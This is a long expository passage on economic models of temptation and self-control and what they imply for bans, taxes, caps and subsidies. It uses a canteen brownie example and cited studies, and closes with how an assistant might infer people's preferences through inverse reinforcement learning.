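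That is an implausibly large fee for locking up $10,000. A need for cash in emergencies would reduce it, but a sizeable self-control cost in household spending is still hard to reconcile with the low prices people pay for commitment elsewhere. The conflict would be smaller if people already limit what tempts them, for example by treating their savings as off limits, as Fudenberg and Levine suggest with mental pocket cash. The accessible money on a household's bank statement would then overstate how much it has to resist spending.

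Households hold much of their wealth in forms that are hard to spend. Ashraf and colleagues, citing Laibson, list pension plans, mortgages and even overpaying income tax as everyday commitments. But people may choose a pension for the tax relief or employer's contribution it often brings, and a mortgage because they want a house. The Philippine account is a cleaner test because it offered no extra return, and about seven in ten clients turned it down. To separate the two models, a bank would have to offer to restrict withdrawals of money that clients would have left alone anyway, and see whether they would accept a lower interest rate in exchange for the restriction.

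## Welfare calculations: removing, taxing or capping a tempting option

A commitment binds only the person who chooses it, but a ban, cap or tax applies to everyone. To tell whether such a policy does more good than harm, economists need a way to measure each person's welfare, and the models of temptation use different measures.

### Three standards

Economists who model present bias usually judge a policy by long-run utility, so removing the brownie is worth 6 units to someone who would have eaten it and nothing to someone who would have eaten the apple anyway.

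A more cautious standard counts a change as an improvement only if at least one of a person's selves gains and none loses. Removing the brownie from a present-biased person who would eat it fails this test because the lunchtime self loses, and putting it back fails because the morning self loses. But the selves sometimes agree. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, describes someone who saves nothing because they expect their next self to spend any savings. That next self might welcome a limit on its spending, because otherwise it will inherit nothing.

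Under temptation preferences, the welfare standard is the person's own ranking of menus. By that ranking, removing the brownie is worth 3 units to someone who resists it and 6 to someone who gives in. This standard counts the strain of resisting as a real loss, which is open to dispute.

### A ban for 100 people

Suppose 100 people eat at a canteen. Sixty resist the brownie and 30 give in. The other 10 simply like it better than the apple, and each loses 6 units if the cook stops serving it.

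| Group | People | Gain from a ban under present bias | Gain from a ban under temptation preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | 60 | 0 | 180 |
| Give in | 30 | 180 | 180 |
| Like the brownie better | 10 | −60 | −60 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 300 |

The extra 180 units go to people who eat an apple both before and after the ban. The canteen's records would show only that 40 fewer brownies were sold, so an economist who valued the ban by changes in what people ate would miss this gain. The records also wouldn't show which of the 40 brownie eaters were giving in to temptation.

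How sure one has to be about those 40 people depends on the model. Under present bias, the ban does good only if more than 20 of them are giving in. Under temptation preferences, it does good unless more than 35 of them really like brownies. Both calculations assume that a unit of utility counts the same for everyone, which cannot be established from how each person ranks menus.

With smoking bans, former smokers who still feel tempted are like the 60. Toussaert notes that a ban also makes people who have recently quit less likely to relapse. Counting failed attempts to quit would capture that benefit, but not the relief of having less to resist. Analysts could instead ask people what they would pay for the ban. The answers would include that relief, but people may answer hypothetical questions carelessly, have little money to offer or underestimate their own self-control problems. The relief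 could also be small, since someone who quit twenty years ago may no longer feel tempted.

### Bans, caps and taxes

Suppose the cook caps the brownie at half a portion and makes up the rest of the lunch with half an apple. If every payoff scales in proportion, the people who used to give in will eat this mixed lunch and gain 3 units each, while those who like brownies will lose 3 each. The 60 resisters still eat a whole apple, so the cap doesn't restrict them, but the most tempting lunch on offer is now half as tempting. Their self-control cost falls from 3 to 1.5. If the cost rises with the square of the temptation, it falls by three-quarters instead. As Toussaert points out, a cap can help people who would have consumed less than the limit anyway.

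Suppose the government instead leaves the brownie on sale but adds a tax of slightly more than 3 units, payable later, and returns the revenue to the whole group. Like the fine considered earlier, this tax is just large enough to make people with a β of 0.4 choose the apple. Under present bias, the 30 who used to give in therefore gain 6 units each. The ten who like brownies keep buying them, and the tax they pay goes back to the group, so the total gain is 180, compared with 120 under the ban.

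With temptation preferences, the result depends on whether a tax billed later makes the brownie less tempting. Suppose first that it leaves the brownie's *v* unchanged. For someone who gives in, *v* is 7, and the tax lowers *u* from 4 to 1. The brownie's total falls to 8, below the apple's 10, so the person eats the apple. But they now have to resist 7 units of temptation, so the menu is worth 3 to them, compared with 4 before the tax. The tax leaves them worse off despite the healthier lunch, and people who were already resisting the brownie gain nothing.

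If the tax also reduces the brownie's *v* by the full 3 units, the resisters have nothing left to resist and gain 3 each. The people who used to give in now eat the apple at a self-control cost of 4. The menu is then worth 6 to them, which is 2 more than before.

| Policy | Present bias | Temptation preferences, tax leaves *v* unchanged | Temptation preferences, tax lowers *v* in full |
|---|---|---|---|
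| Ban | 120 | 300 | 300 |
| Cap at half a brownie | 60 | 150 | 150 |
| Tax of just over 3 units | 180 | −30 | 240 |

The tax is the best of the three policies under present bias and the worst in the middle column. The two models can therefore imply opposite policies for the same canteen, even if they predict the same food choices for each person before the policy begins.

In *Harmful Addiction*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) reach a similar conclusion about drugs. In their model, taxes on them reduce welfare, while prohibitive policies may increase it. They call consumption compulsive if it differs from what the person would have chosen with commitment available, and a good addictive if consuming it leads to more compulsive consumption of the same good. Their formula for the value of a menu is the highest *u* + *v* on the menu minus the highest *v*. A tax that leaves temptation unchanged can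 lower the first term but not the second, so it can make the person worse off but never better off.

In some versions of the model, addicts also restrict themselves by checking into a rehabilitation clinic from time to time, and their drug use increases in each period between visits. A clinic that keeps drugs out works like a temporary ban that the person has chosen.

### Subsidies that weaken temptation

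With saving, a price change can weaken the temptation itself. Krusell and colleagues study a government that taxes income to subsidise saving. In the two-period version of their model, they prove that some subsidy always improves welfare if people are tempted to be too impatient.

Suppose that everyone earns $100 and saves $20, but is tempted to save only $5. A 10 percent subsidy on saving costs the government $2 per person, which it raises with a 2 percent income tax. Someone who saves $20 gets their $2 back. Someone who gave in would pay the same tax but collect only 50 cents, so they could spend $93.50 today instead of $95. The subsidy therefore makes giving in less attractive, even to people who never do it.

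In the proof, the initial gain from a small subsidy comes entirely from this weaker temptation. Higher saving also raises wages and lowers the return on capital, which benefits anyone who saves less than average. This effect offsets part of the gain but, in the model, never all of it.

Toussaert cites this research for the claim that subsidies are effective only if self-control is low and people usually give in. That is too strong, because the proof holds for any strength of temptation. But a subsidy may help very little, as Krusell and colleagues show with simulations in a 2003 draft. They separate two costs of temptation. One is what a household would give up to be free of the strain while saving the same amount, and the other is what it would then gain by changing how much it saves. Three of their cases, with both costs as a share of consumption and both gains as a share of wealth, are:

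| Cost of strain | Cost of saving too little | Best subsidy rate | Gain from the subsidy | Gain from ending the temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.00% | 0.90% | 0.39% | 0.68% |
| 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.02% | 6.13% |
| 1.00% | 1.00% | 0.90% | 0.40% | 6.16% |

The gain from the subsidy depends almost entirely on how much people undersave. Adding a lot of strain, as in the third row, hardly changes the gain. In the second row, where people save nearly the right amount but find it unpleasant, the best subsidy gives them about a third of one percent of what they would gain if the temptation disappeared. It would be more accurate to claim that subsidies do little for people who mostly resist temptation.

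A government that could dictate how much people save would do better than one that subsidizes saving. With logarithmic utility and a standard production function, the best subsidy leads to exactly the saving that a government would order, but people are still worse off with the subsidy because they have to resist spending the money. Krusell and colleagues consider direct orders almost certainly infeasible, but compulsory pensions come fairly close to them. Bucciol (2009), in *Social Security, Self-Control Problems and Unknown Preference Parameters*, simulates the American economy with temptation preferences and finds that Social Security improves welfare if the degree of temptation is at least 11 percent.

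In the published version of their paper, Krusell and colleagues prove that with logarithmic utility and a finite number of periods, the best subsidy rises over time. As the number of periods grows, the best policy approaches a constant subsidy.

### Whose welfare a sin tax serves

The usual argument for "sin taxes" on products such as cigarettes relies on present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, find that present bias tends to make people consume too much of an addictive product. Being aware of the bias can reduce this overconsumption or make it worse. For example, a smoker who expects to give in next year anyway may see less point in abstaining now.

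In 2001, Gruber and Kőszegi modelled smoking as a habit that lowers the smoker's later utility. According to Rasmusen, they found that a large cigarette tax is best for people with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Rasmusen also reports that O'Donoghue and Rabin argued in 2003 that sin taxes may greatly help people with inconsistent preferences while hurting others very little. The canteen shows the same pattern under present bias, since a tax helps the people who give in, and the others as a group lose nothing.

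Gruber and Kőszegi measure welfare by the utility of the earliest self, and Rasmusen objects that this choice is arbitrary. By the next period, another self has become the earliest, so a government that applied the rule literally would have to undo its own policy. Planning ahead also doesn't always improve a decision. Rasmusen imagines someone who commits a year in advance to climbing Everest without oxygen, just to boast about it at a party that night. A government following the rule would enforce that commitment. The rule also counts a later self who suffers from smoking only as far as the earliest self cares about them.

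An alternative test is whether the selves who gain from a ban could compensate those who lose, even if no payment is made. At lunch, the brownie gives 6 more units than the apple but takes away 12 later. If a unit is worth a dollar to every self, the later self would pay up to $12 for the lunchtime self to eat the apple. At any interest rate below 100 percent, $12 later is worth more than the $6 the lunchtime self loses, so the ban passes.

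This test doesn't depend on β, so it could justify a ban even for someone with steep exponential discounting, whose morning and lunchtime selves both want the brownie. But Rasmusen shows that it works only if the person can't borrow freely and isn't saving. A person who is saving has chosen to pass money on to their later self and doesn't want it back, so the later self has nothing to offer the earlier one. For savers, the case for a ban disappears under exponential discounting, and under present bias it survives only for a narrow range of harms. It seems odd that the case against cigarettes should depend on whether the smoker saves.

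Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, also reject the usual standards, because agreement among the selves leaves too many choices undecided and long-run utility can give no weight to a self whose wishes conflict with no other self's. Suppose today's self doesn't mind whether the person spends some money today or tomorrow, tomorrow's self prefers tomorrow, and no other self cares. Spending it tomorrow should count as better, but long-run utility ranks the two plans equally.

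Their proposal, menu-contingent utilitarianism, rescales each self's utility so that its best option on the menu scores 1 and its worst scores 0, then adds the scores. With a β of 0.4, the apple scores 1 for the morning self, 0 for the lunchtime self and 1 for the self who lives with the consequences, so it beats the brownie by 2 to 1. With only two options, the rule amounts to a majority vote, so the result depends on how many selves have a vote. If only the morning and lunchtime selves counted, the apple and the brownie would tie.

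An option that neither self wants can break that tie. Suppose the menu also includes bad fish, which gives no pleasure at lunch and takes away 20 units later. Both selves dislike the fish so much that the gap between the apple and the brownie shrinks on their scales, and it shrinks more for the lunchtime self. The apple now scores 1 + 0.92 and the brownie 0.8 + 1, so the apple wins. Peitler and Schlag consider this sensible because the rest of the menu gives some indication of how much each self cares.

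The fish affects the result here even though it tempts no one, and the rule does not count the strain of resisting. With a β of 0.7, all three selves prefer the apple, and removing the brownie gains nothing. Under the rule, consumption over a lifetime should rise with age, because earlier selves look forward to later pleasures. This result assumes that later selves get nothing from past pleasures, and Peitler and Schlag leave open whether that is plausible.

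They intend the rule for groups as well as for the selves of one person. If the canteen must either ban the brownie or do nothing, and each person's morning ranking counts, the ban wins by 90 to 10 under temptation preferences and by 30 to 10, with 60 people indifferent, under present bias. Counting rankings avoids comparing one person's units with another's, but it gives a resister who gains 3 units as much weight as a brownie lover who loses 6.

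### The case against removal

So far, each person at the canteen has had the same tastes every day. Suppose instead that, as in the earlier example, the brownie is the better lunch by 3 units on 40 percent of days for the 90 people who resist or give in. With a permanent ban, each person who gives in then gains only 2.4 units a day on average, and each resister gains only 0.6 under temptation preferences. Under present bias, each resister now loses 1.2 units a day on average, because without the ban they ate the brownie only on days when it was the better lunch.

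The total gain from the ban drops from 300 to 48 under temptation preferences and from 120 to −60 under present bias. So with even a moderate need for flexibility, whether the ban does good or harm depends on the model.

A policymaker may also wrongly class people as tempted. The ban's total gain of 300 with fixed tastes depends on all 60 apple eaters finding the brownie hard to resist. If only a third of them do, roughly the share among those who left the story unread in Toussaert's experiment, the gain falls to 180. Further mistakes about the 40 brownie eaters would reduce it faster, because each person who turns out to like brownies changes a gain of 6 into a loss of 6.

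Krusell and colleagues also question why people who would be better off being told what to do don't pay someone to tell them, and suggest that religion may already provide this service. Where people can arrange such restrictions for themselves, a government ban may add little, and it also binds those who don't want it. But people who don't recognise their self-control problem won't look for a solution.

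*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a lender imposed a restriction that few people would choose. It covered about 4,500 customers of a pawnshop chain in Mexico City, who left gold jewellery and received 70 percent of its value in cash. Under the usual contract, borrowers could repay at any time within 105 days, but they lost the gold and anything they had already paid if they neither repaid nor renewed the loan. The alternative required three monthly instalments, with a late fee of 2 percent of the instalment. Each day, a computer assigned each branch to offer the usual contract, impose instalments or let borrowers choose.

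Compulsory instalments reduced borrowers' average costs by 183 pesos, or 19 percent, and cut the default rate by 7.7 percentage points from 44 percent. Only 11 percent of borrowers chose instalments when they had the option. But by comparing days with compulsory instalments to days with a choice, DiTraglia and colleagues estimated that compulsory instalments saved the other 89 percent an average of 192 pesos.

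Overconfidence is a likely reason for the low demand. Borrowers put their chance of recovering their gold at 92 percent on average, far above the actual rate. By contrast, American payday borrowers predicted their future borrowing fairly accurately in a study by Allcott and others, which DiTraglia and colleagues cite. Allcott and others concluded that banning the loans or capping their size more tightly was unlikely to improve welfare. How well people understand their own behaviour may therefore matter more than how harmful a loan looks to an outsider.

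Lower costs for pawnshop borrowers don't necessarily mean higher welfare. Some people would miss the instalments anyway, and if they eventually recovered their gold, they would have paid late fees for nothing. DiTraglia and colleagues also acknowledge that stress about missed payments could outweigh the savings, but they didn't measure this stress.

Instalments resemble the brownie tax more than the ban, because borrowers can still spend the money on something else and pay a late fee. If setting aside the money for each payment takes self-control, the lender's records include the money saved but not the effort. The average saving was 107 pesos after subtracting the cost of paying early, calculated at the pawnshop's own interest rate. The instalments would therefore leave the average borrower worse off if the extra strain and worry were worse than losing about 107 pesos per loan.

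## Self-reports and arguments: is the strain of resisting a loss?

Under temptation preferences, the canteen's ban produced a gain of 300 units, 180 of which went to people who eat an apple with or without the ban. Whether those 180 units belong in the total depends on what "self-control cost" means. It could mean that resisting feels bad, that it makes a person's life go worse, or only that the person would rather not have to resist.

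A person can find something unpleasant, choose to avoid it, or be better off without it, and each of these can be true without the others. The last mile of a marathon hurts, but few runners want a shorter race. A student might block the internet before an exam because it wastes time, even if ignoring it wouldn't feel unpleasant. And people often avoid conversations that would do them good.

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula represents only what a person would rather avoid, not why, so researchers who want to know how resisting feels have to ask people. Only someone who judges welfare by people's own choices, as Gul and Pesendorfer do, can count the 180 units as a loss without further argument. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasant experiences, or of good character, needs another reason to count them.

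### Desires in daily life

In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues recorded how often people resist their desires. For a week, 205 adults in and around the German city of Würzburg, most of them students, carried a device that beeped seven times a day. At each beep they reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour. They rated how strong it was and how much it conflicted with their goals, and said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

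The participants reported 7,827 desires and tried to resist 42 percent of them. They acted on 17 percent of the desires they resisted and 70 percent of the others. So they resisted and did not act on about a third of all desires, or roughly two a day per person, counting only the moments the beeps covered. If each of these involves even a small loss, the losses add up. Some resisted desires would have gone unfulfilled anyway, since 30 percent of the unresisted ones did too.

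Resisting a desire usually worked, though less often when the desire was stronger. Hofmann and colleagues estimate that people who tried to resist gave in to 11 percent of the weakest desires and 26 percent of those they rated "irresistible".

Participants reported how they felt afterwards, but they weren't asked how unpleasant it was to resist. Giving in to a desire that conflicted with a goal added much less to their happiness than satisfying an unproblematic one, and guilt, pride and regret statistically accounted for the difference. Yet people also felt regret when they held back. Their average regret was 0.96 when they didn't act on a tempting desire and 0.87 when they did, compared with 0.17 after they satisfied an unproblematic desire.

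The regret people feel after resisting a temptation looks like a cost of resisting, but regret also averaged 0.76 when people went without something unproblematic. Most of the regret therefore seems to come from missing out, not from the struggle. A person who misses the brownie may still miss it after the cook stops serving it, so a ban might not remove this part of the discomfort.

### Who resists least

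People who score high on self-control questionnaires don't seem to spend much of their time resisting temptation. In the Würzburg study, they had weaker desires and less conflict between desires and goals. At a given level of conflict, they also resisted less often than low scorers (35 versus 42 percent of the time). When they did resist, they were not detectably more successful. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) also challenges the view that such people are unusually disciplined at resisting temptation.

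Perhaps these people arrange their lives to avoid temptation because they would rather not have to resist it. That would support counting the strain as a loss. Independent raters judged the kinds of desires these people reported to be less problematic, which suggests that they do meet fewer temptations. But the correlation was only −0.20, and someone who doesn't care for brownies would produce the same record. A person for whom the brownie has a *v* of 0 doesn't need to resist it at lunch or ask the cook for help.

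This also makes it hard to attribute the benefits of self-control to resisting temptation. Stavrova and Kokkoris asked 460 American adults every day for a week how meaningful their lives felt, and those with more self-control reported more meaning. If people with more self-control resist less often than others, something else about them may explain the difference.

### Effort people avoid and effort they seek

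If resisting is a form of mental effort, there is plenty of evidence that it feels bad. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews studies in which people avoid demanding tasks when easier ones offer the same reward, and accept smaller rewards to escape them. During hard tasks, people tense a muscle used in frowning and report stress, fatigue and frustration.

These findings support a simple case for counting strain as a loss. If two dental treatments work equally well and one hurts less, the less painful one is better. A resister eats the same apple whether or not the brownie is on the menu, so lunch without the strain seems better too. The resister also ranks the menu without the brownie higher, and anyone who wants to overrule that ranking should have a reason.

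One possible reason is that people also value effort. Mountaineers choose climbs because they are hard, and people will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for the same furniture ready-made. Many animals work for food even when they could get identical food without work. Inzlicht and colleagues distinguish effort that makes its product more valuable from effort that is itself rewarding. They also ask whether people value the effort before, during or only after it.

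Suppose an apple tastes better to someone who has just turned down a brownie. This gives them a reason to keep the brownie on the menu only if they foresee it in the morning. In seven of the twelve theories and phenomena that Inzlicht and colleagues list, effort adds value only to its product and only in retrospect. A person could therefore pay to avoid resisting, have to resist anyway, and be glad afterwards that they had to.

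The later judgement may not be the better one, because people may persuade themselves that a struggle was worthwhile. Self-persuasion can't be the whole explanation, since even locusts prefer food they obtained when they were in a worse state. Assembling furniture and climbing mountains are also rather different from resisting a brownie.

How people feel about having resisted varies too. The University of Cologne's *Did you know that resisting temptations makes certain persons more satisfied* (2019) summarises 11 studies by Kokkoris, Hölzl and Alós-Ferrer, with more than 3,000 participants. People who usually decide by reasons were more satisfied after resisting than people who usually decide by feelings, and less satisfied after giving in. The researchers attribute this to whether people felt true to themselves. A single figure for the strain, such as 3 units for everyone, could hide such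 differences.

### Temperance, continence and credit

Aristotle ranked temperance above continence. A temperate person wants only what they think they should have, while a continent person also wants things they think they shouldn't have, but resists them. He ranked two others below both: the person who gives in against their better judgement, and the intemperate person, who sees nothing wrong with giving in. *Notes on Self-Control* repeats his comparison of these two to cities. The intemperate person is like a city with bad laws, and the person who gives in against their better judgement is like a city that has good laws but doesn't enforce them.

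At lunch, the continent person is the resister, and the temperate person isn't tempted by the brownie. Aristotle's ranking gives little support to a ban on brownies. Removing the brownie would raise the value of the resister's lunch from 7 to 10, and so would losing the desire for it. But only losing the desire would make the resister temperate, because a resister in a canteen without brownies still wants one.

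Immanuel Kant's view, at least as loosely summarized in Big Questions Online's *Is It Better to Overcome Temptation or Never to Feel Tempted?*, points the other way. A person who does the right thing because they want to is only following their desires and deserves no special moral credit. West (2023) gives a related reason to respect resistance, which is that self-control, like courage and patience, is a virtue that consists in managing one's motives well, whatever they are. On this view, removing the brownie takes away a chance to exercise a virtue. But that is a weak reason to leave it there, since we don't create dangers to give people a chance to be brave.

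Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom tested which view ordinary people hold. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity*, they told 65 children aged three to five and 61 adults about two characters who had both kept a promise to tidy up, though only one had been tempted to break it. When asked who should get a prize, 69 percent of the adults chose the tempted character and 78 percent of the children chose the untempted one.

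Adults' answers depend on the temptation. Berman and Small (2018), in *Discipline and Desire*, found that people admire willpower in someone who skips dessert, but in matters such as marital fidelity they prefer someone who never felt tempted. A wish to cheat reflects badly on a person's values in a way that a taste for dessert does not. Kant's argument is hard to use here because it concerns moral duties, where people admire the untempted more, and eating an apple for lunch is not a moral duty.

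Even for harmless treats, the preference for the tempted resister depends on the scenario. In one experiment in *Temptation and Virtue* (2025), 63 percent of participants gave more praise to the tempted person when the story said the other person disliked the treat, compared with 53 percent when the story left that out. Part of the effect seems to come from people giving little credit for turning down something one wouldn't enjoy. In a later experiment with different scenarios, the difference in praise for resisting non-moral temptations disappeared.

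Admiration is also poor evidence that resisting is good for the person who does it. People may admire a resister because resisting is hard, in which case their admiration would be a sign that the strain is a loss. Berman and Small found that people also admire those who have rid themselves of a taste for a non-moral vice, so admiration doesn't require the strain to continue.

### Resisting with eyes open

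All these arguments depend on the assumption that people who resist feel some strain. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that a person can keep their attention on a temptation and still refuse it, because today's choice serves as a test case for later ones and this makes refusing worth more to them at that moment.

Ainslie illustrates this with a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. If an angel reveals that the smoker will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever happens now, refusing seems pointless. If the angel reveals that they will never smoke again after today, one last cigarette seems harmless. Refusing seems worth the effort only while the smoker is unsure whether they will quit, because giving in would then make them less confident that they will.

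In the lunch example, with a β of 0.4, the brownie is worth 1.2 more than the apple at the moment of choice. But the apple is 6 units better in the long run, so choosing it over the brownie at a future lunch is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 today. If giving in today would raise the chance of giving in at each of the next ten lunches by more than 5 percentage points, the expected loss is more than 10 × 0.05 × 2.4 = 1.2. That outweighs the brownie's advantage, so the person eats the apple.

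Ainslie thinks this works best if people discount along a true hyperbola, dividing a reward's value by 1 + *k* × delay. Suppose four rewards of 10 units each arrive after 10, 20, 30 and 40 periods, and the first is worth 1 unit today. All four together are then worth 2.15 units under the hyperbola but only 1.11 under exponential discounting. The extra weight on distant rewards gives even an impatient person a reason to protect them. The lunch calculation didn't need a hyperbola because it set δ to 1, and Ainslie acknowledges that a quasi-hyperbolic discounter who is already patient about the long run might reason the same way.

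A study by Kirby and Guastello, which Ainslie describes, provides some experimental support. Students chose repeatedly between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. More of them chose the larger reward when they had to make all five choices at once. Suggesting to students who chose one at a time that today's choice was the best guide to later ones also made them more patient, though less so than choosing all at once did.

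Ainslie objects that Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control cost confuses the extra motivation a person needs with the strain they feel. Suppose a doctor's warning raises the apple's *u* from 10 to 20 and leaves every *v* unchanged. The formula still gives a self-control cost of 3, but Ainslie would expect refusing the brownie to become easier, because close choices take the most effort. The formula also gives no self-control cost to someone who gives in when the totals are 11 and 10, although that person may have struggled hard to resist.

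Ainslie cites as evidence Orthodox Jews who smoke on other days but never on the Sabbath, and who report that abstaining takes little effort. A firm rule may have made the struggle unnecessary. They may also be less tempted because they see fewer people smoking that day. If rules do work this well, some of the 60 resisters at the canteen would gain nothing from a ban, because they decided long ago not to eat brownies.

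Ainslie's account explains why a person with strong present bias might eat the apple but not, by itself, why that person would pay to have the brownie removed. To explain that, Ainslie points to the burdens resisting puts on some people, such as worry about a lapse and an unsatisfied appetite. These are reasons to count strain as a loss, but only when people feel it, and economists can't calculate its size from the formula.

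### Learning from resisting

In Bénabou and Tirole's 2004 model, which Ainslie summarises, resisting has a further value. People don't fully remember how strong their past urges were, so they judge their own willpower by what they have done. Resisting today gives them evidence that they can do it again, which they wouldn't get from eating an apple when nothing else is available.

This knowledge can be useful. Suppose someone thinks their β is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7, and can pay the cook 2 units a day to remove the brownie. If they always pay, each lunch is worth 8. If they leave the brownie on the menu once, that lunch is worth 7 on average, but they learn their β. From then on, they pay only if they need to, which makes each later lunch worth 9 on average. Compared with always paying, the test loses an average of 1 unit at the first lunch and gains an average of 1 unit at every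 later lunch.

After one such test, the person knows the answer and learns nothing from resisting a second brownie. Real people are less predictable and may need several tests, but someone who has refused brownies for a year has little left to learn. If each refusal is still a strain, gaining self-knowledge can't justify that strain forever.

Henden and Altehenger (2025) argue in *The Hidden Values of Resisting Temptation* that the effort of resisting can make an activity feel more meaningful and give people a kind of self-knowledge that they can't get by avoiding temptation. Resisting repeatedly may keep adding meaning even after it stops providing new information about β. But their argument leaves open whether these benefits outweigh the strain of resisting at an ordinary lunch.

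Resisting may also be good practice for later temptations. Inzlicht and colleagues describe experiments in which students and children rewarded for difficult tasks later worked harder on unrelated ones. Rats that had to press a lever forcefully for food later persisted longer on a runway. If resisting works the same way, a strain of 3 units that lowered the self-control cost by 0.05 at each later lunch would be offset after 60 lunches.

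In the short run, the evidence suggests that resisting temptation makes later resistance harder. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) found that people who had resisted more often and more recently were less successful at resisting later the same day. A day full of strong temptations could produce that pattern without any fatigue. Even if resisting is tiring, it could still build self-control over months, as tiring exercise can build strength. But neither possibility shows that refusing brownies makes them easier to refuse later.

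The benefit of practice also has to come from resisting, because going without brownies might weaken the craving just as much if the cook stopped serving them. And practice helps only if the person will face more temptations. If the canteen never serves brownies again, the skill is useless there, though it could still help at a birthday party.

### Choosing to keep the brownie

A person who values resisting more than they dislike the strain should prefer {apple, brownie} to {apple}, even if they intend to eat the apple. Suppose resisting involves 3 units of strain and 4 units of pride. Then {apple, brownie} is worth 10 − 3 + 4 = 11, compared with 10 for {apple}.

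Temptation preferences rule this out, because the self-control cost can be zero but never negative. If the person eats the apple, the full menu is worth at most 10. Kopylov's extra term for self-deception doesn't change this, because it depends on the best item available and so adds the same amount to both menus.

An economist couldn't conclude from this ranking that the person valued resisting. Suppose someone else never feels tempted, but on one day in ten the brownie is worth 20 to them, perhaps because they skipped breakfast. The full menu is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 to them as well. If asked what they will probably eat, they would say "the apple" and usually be right. The same doubt applies to the 25 subjects in New York who preferred the open menu even though nearly all predicted that someone like them would leave the story unread.

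Changing the menu could help separate the two motives. The cook might replace the brownie with a plain sandwich, which is just as useful after a missed breakfast but tempts nobody. Someone who wants flexibility would be equally happy with the sandwich, but someone who values resisting would want the brownie back. A person who only dislikes having others decide for them might accept either, so the cook would also need to ask how they feel about removing options themselves.

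### The canteen with strain revalued

The value of a ban changes a lot if the strain of resisting isn't counted as a loss, or if resisting is worth 1 unit to each of the 60 people after subtracting any strain. The other 40 people's gains and losses stay the same in both cases.

| How resisting counts | 60 who resist | 30 who give in | 10 who like the brownie better | Total gain from a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
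| A loss of 3 each | 180 | 180 | −60 | 300 |
| Neutral | 0 | 180 | −60 | 120 |
| A benefit of 1 each | −60 | 180 | −60 | 60 |

The ban still does good in all three cases, but it would do harm if resisting were worth more than 2 units to each of the 60 people. They could also differ in how resisting affects them. If half of them lose 3 units by resisting and the other half gain 1, the ban's net benefit is 180 units.

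An economist could reach the neutral total of 120, which matches the total under present bias, in two ways. The 60 people might not mind having the brownie there, in which case they rank {apple} and {apple, brownie} equally and are not resisters. Or they might mind, and the economist might decide that their discomfort doesn't count. They would then still vote for the ban, and the economist would have to explain to them why being spared a daily struggle is no benefit.

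## Learning a person's preferences under each model

The canteen calculations took it as known which 60 people were resisting the brownie and which 10 liked it better. An assistant that plans someone's lunches has to infer which group that person is in from what they do and say, which requires a model of how preferences lead to choices.

### Working backwards from choices

Computer scientists call the usual method inverse reinforcement learning. The learner assumes a rule that turns preferences into choices. It then calculates how probable the observed choices would be under each candidate set of preferences, and favours the sets that make those choices most probable. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the method to a theory in cognitive science that people understand each other in much the same way.

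Suppose someone has eaten the brownie at ten lunches in a row, and an assistant initially considers two explanations equally likely. Either the person has a β of 0.4 and long-run totals of 10 for the apple and 4 for the brownie, or they have no present bias and the totals are reversed. Choices are slightly random, and each unit of difference in value multiplies the odds of picking the better option by about 2.7. The present-biased person would then eat the brownie at 77 percent of lunches and the brownie lover at nearly all of them, so ten brownies favour the second explanation by about 14 to 1. If the person now orders an apple for the following day, the odds become about 27 to 1 in favour of present bias, because a brownie lover would almost never place that order. An assistant that had never considered present bias would have to attribute the order to chance.

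*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gave an early demonstration with simulated people who walk around a grid looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes into the shop instead. She is naive, so she didn't foresee that she would give in to temptation once she was close to the doughnuts. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

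The program infers what led to such walks by comparing many combinations of tastes, beliefs, randomness and discounting. Each restaurant can have both an immediate and a delayed payoff. From Alice's walk, the program infers that, unless she chose largely at random, she is naive and prefers the cafe, but not strongly enough to have resisted the doughnuts. In another test, someone ate at the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. The program gave a 59 percent probability that this person preferred the cafe, while a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts.

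Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgement. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the cafe before, they rated temptation as the best explanation for both Alice's walk and Beth's. Without that background, other people more often suggested that the walker liked one shop better or didn't know which places were open, and the program also ranked those explanations above temptation. In the test with three meals, 54 percent of 50 people thought the walker preferred the cafe. That is close to the program's 59 percent, but people were almost evenly split. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that human guesses are an imperfect standard, because observers can be wrong about what someone wants.

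### What each model counts as evidence

Under present bias, a learner can infer long-run preferences directly from choices made well in advance, but it has to correct immediate choices for β. Suppose it knows that the brownie gives 6 more units of pleasure at lunch than the apple, and it infers from the 77 percent that the brownie is worth 1.2 units more at the moment of choice. The brownie's later disadvantage, multiplied by β, must then be 4.8 units. With a β of 0.4, that disadvantage is 12 units, so the apple is 6 units better in the long run. A learner that wrongly took β to be 0.7 would put the apple's advantage at 0.9 units, and with any β above 0.8 it would conclude that the brownie was the better lunch.

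This correction also depends on knowing how much of each payoff comes at lunch. A second person might have a β of 0.4 and get 2.4 units from the brownie at lunch and 10 later. At the moment of choice, the brownie is worth 2.4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4, as before, so both people eat it equally often. But the second person's long-run total for the brownie is 12.4, more than the apple's 10. An assistant could not learn which of them to help towards the apple from their lunch choices alone, however many it observed.

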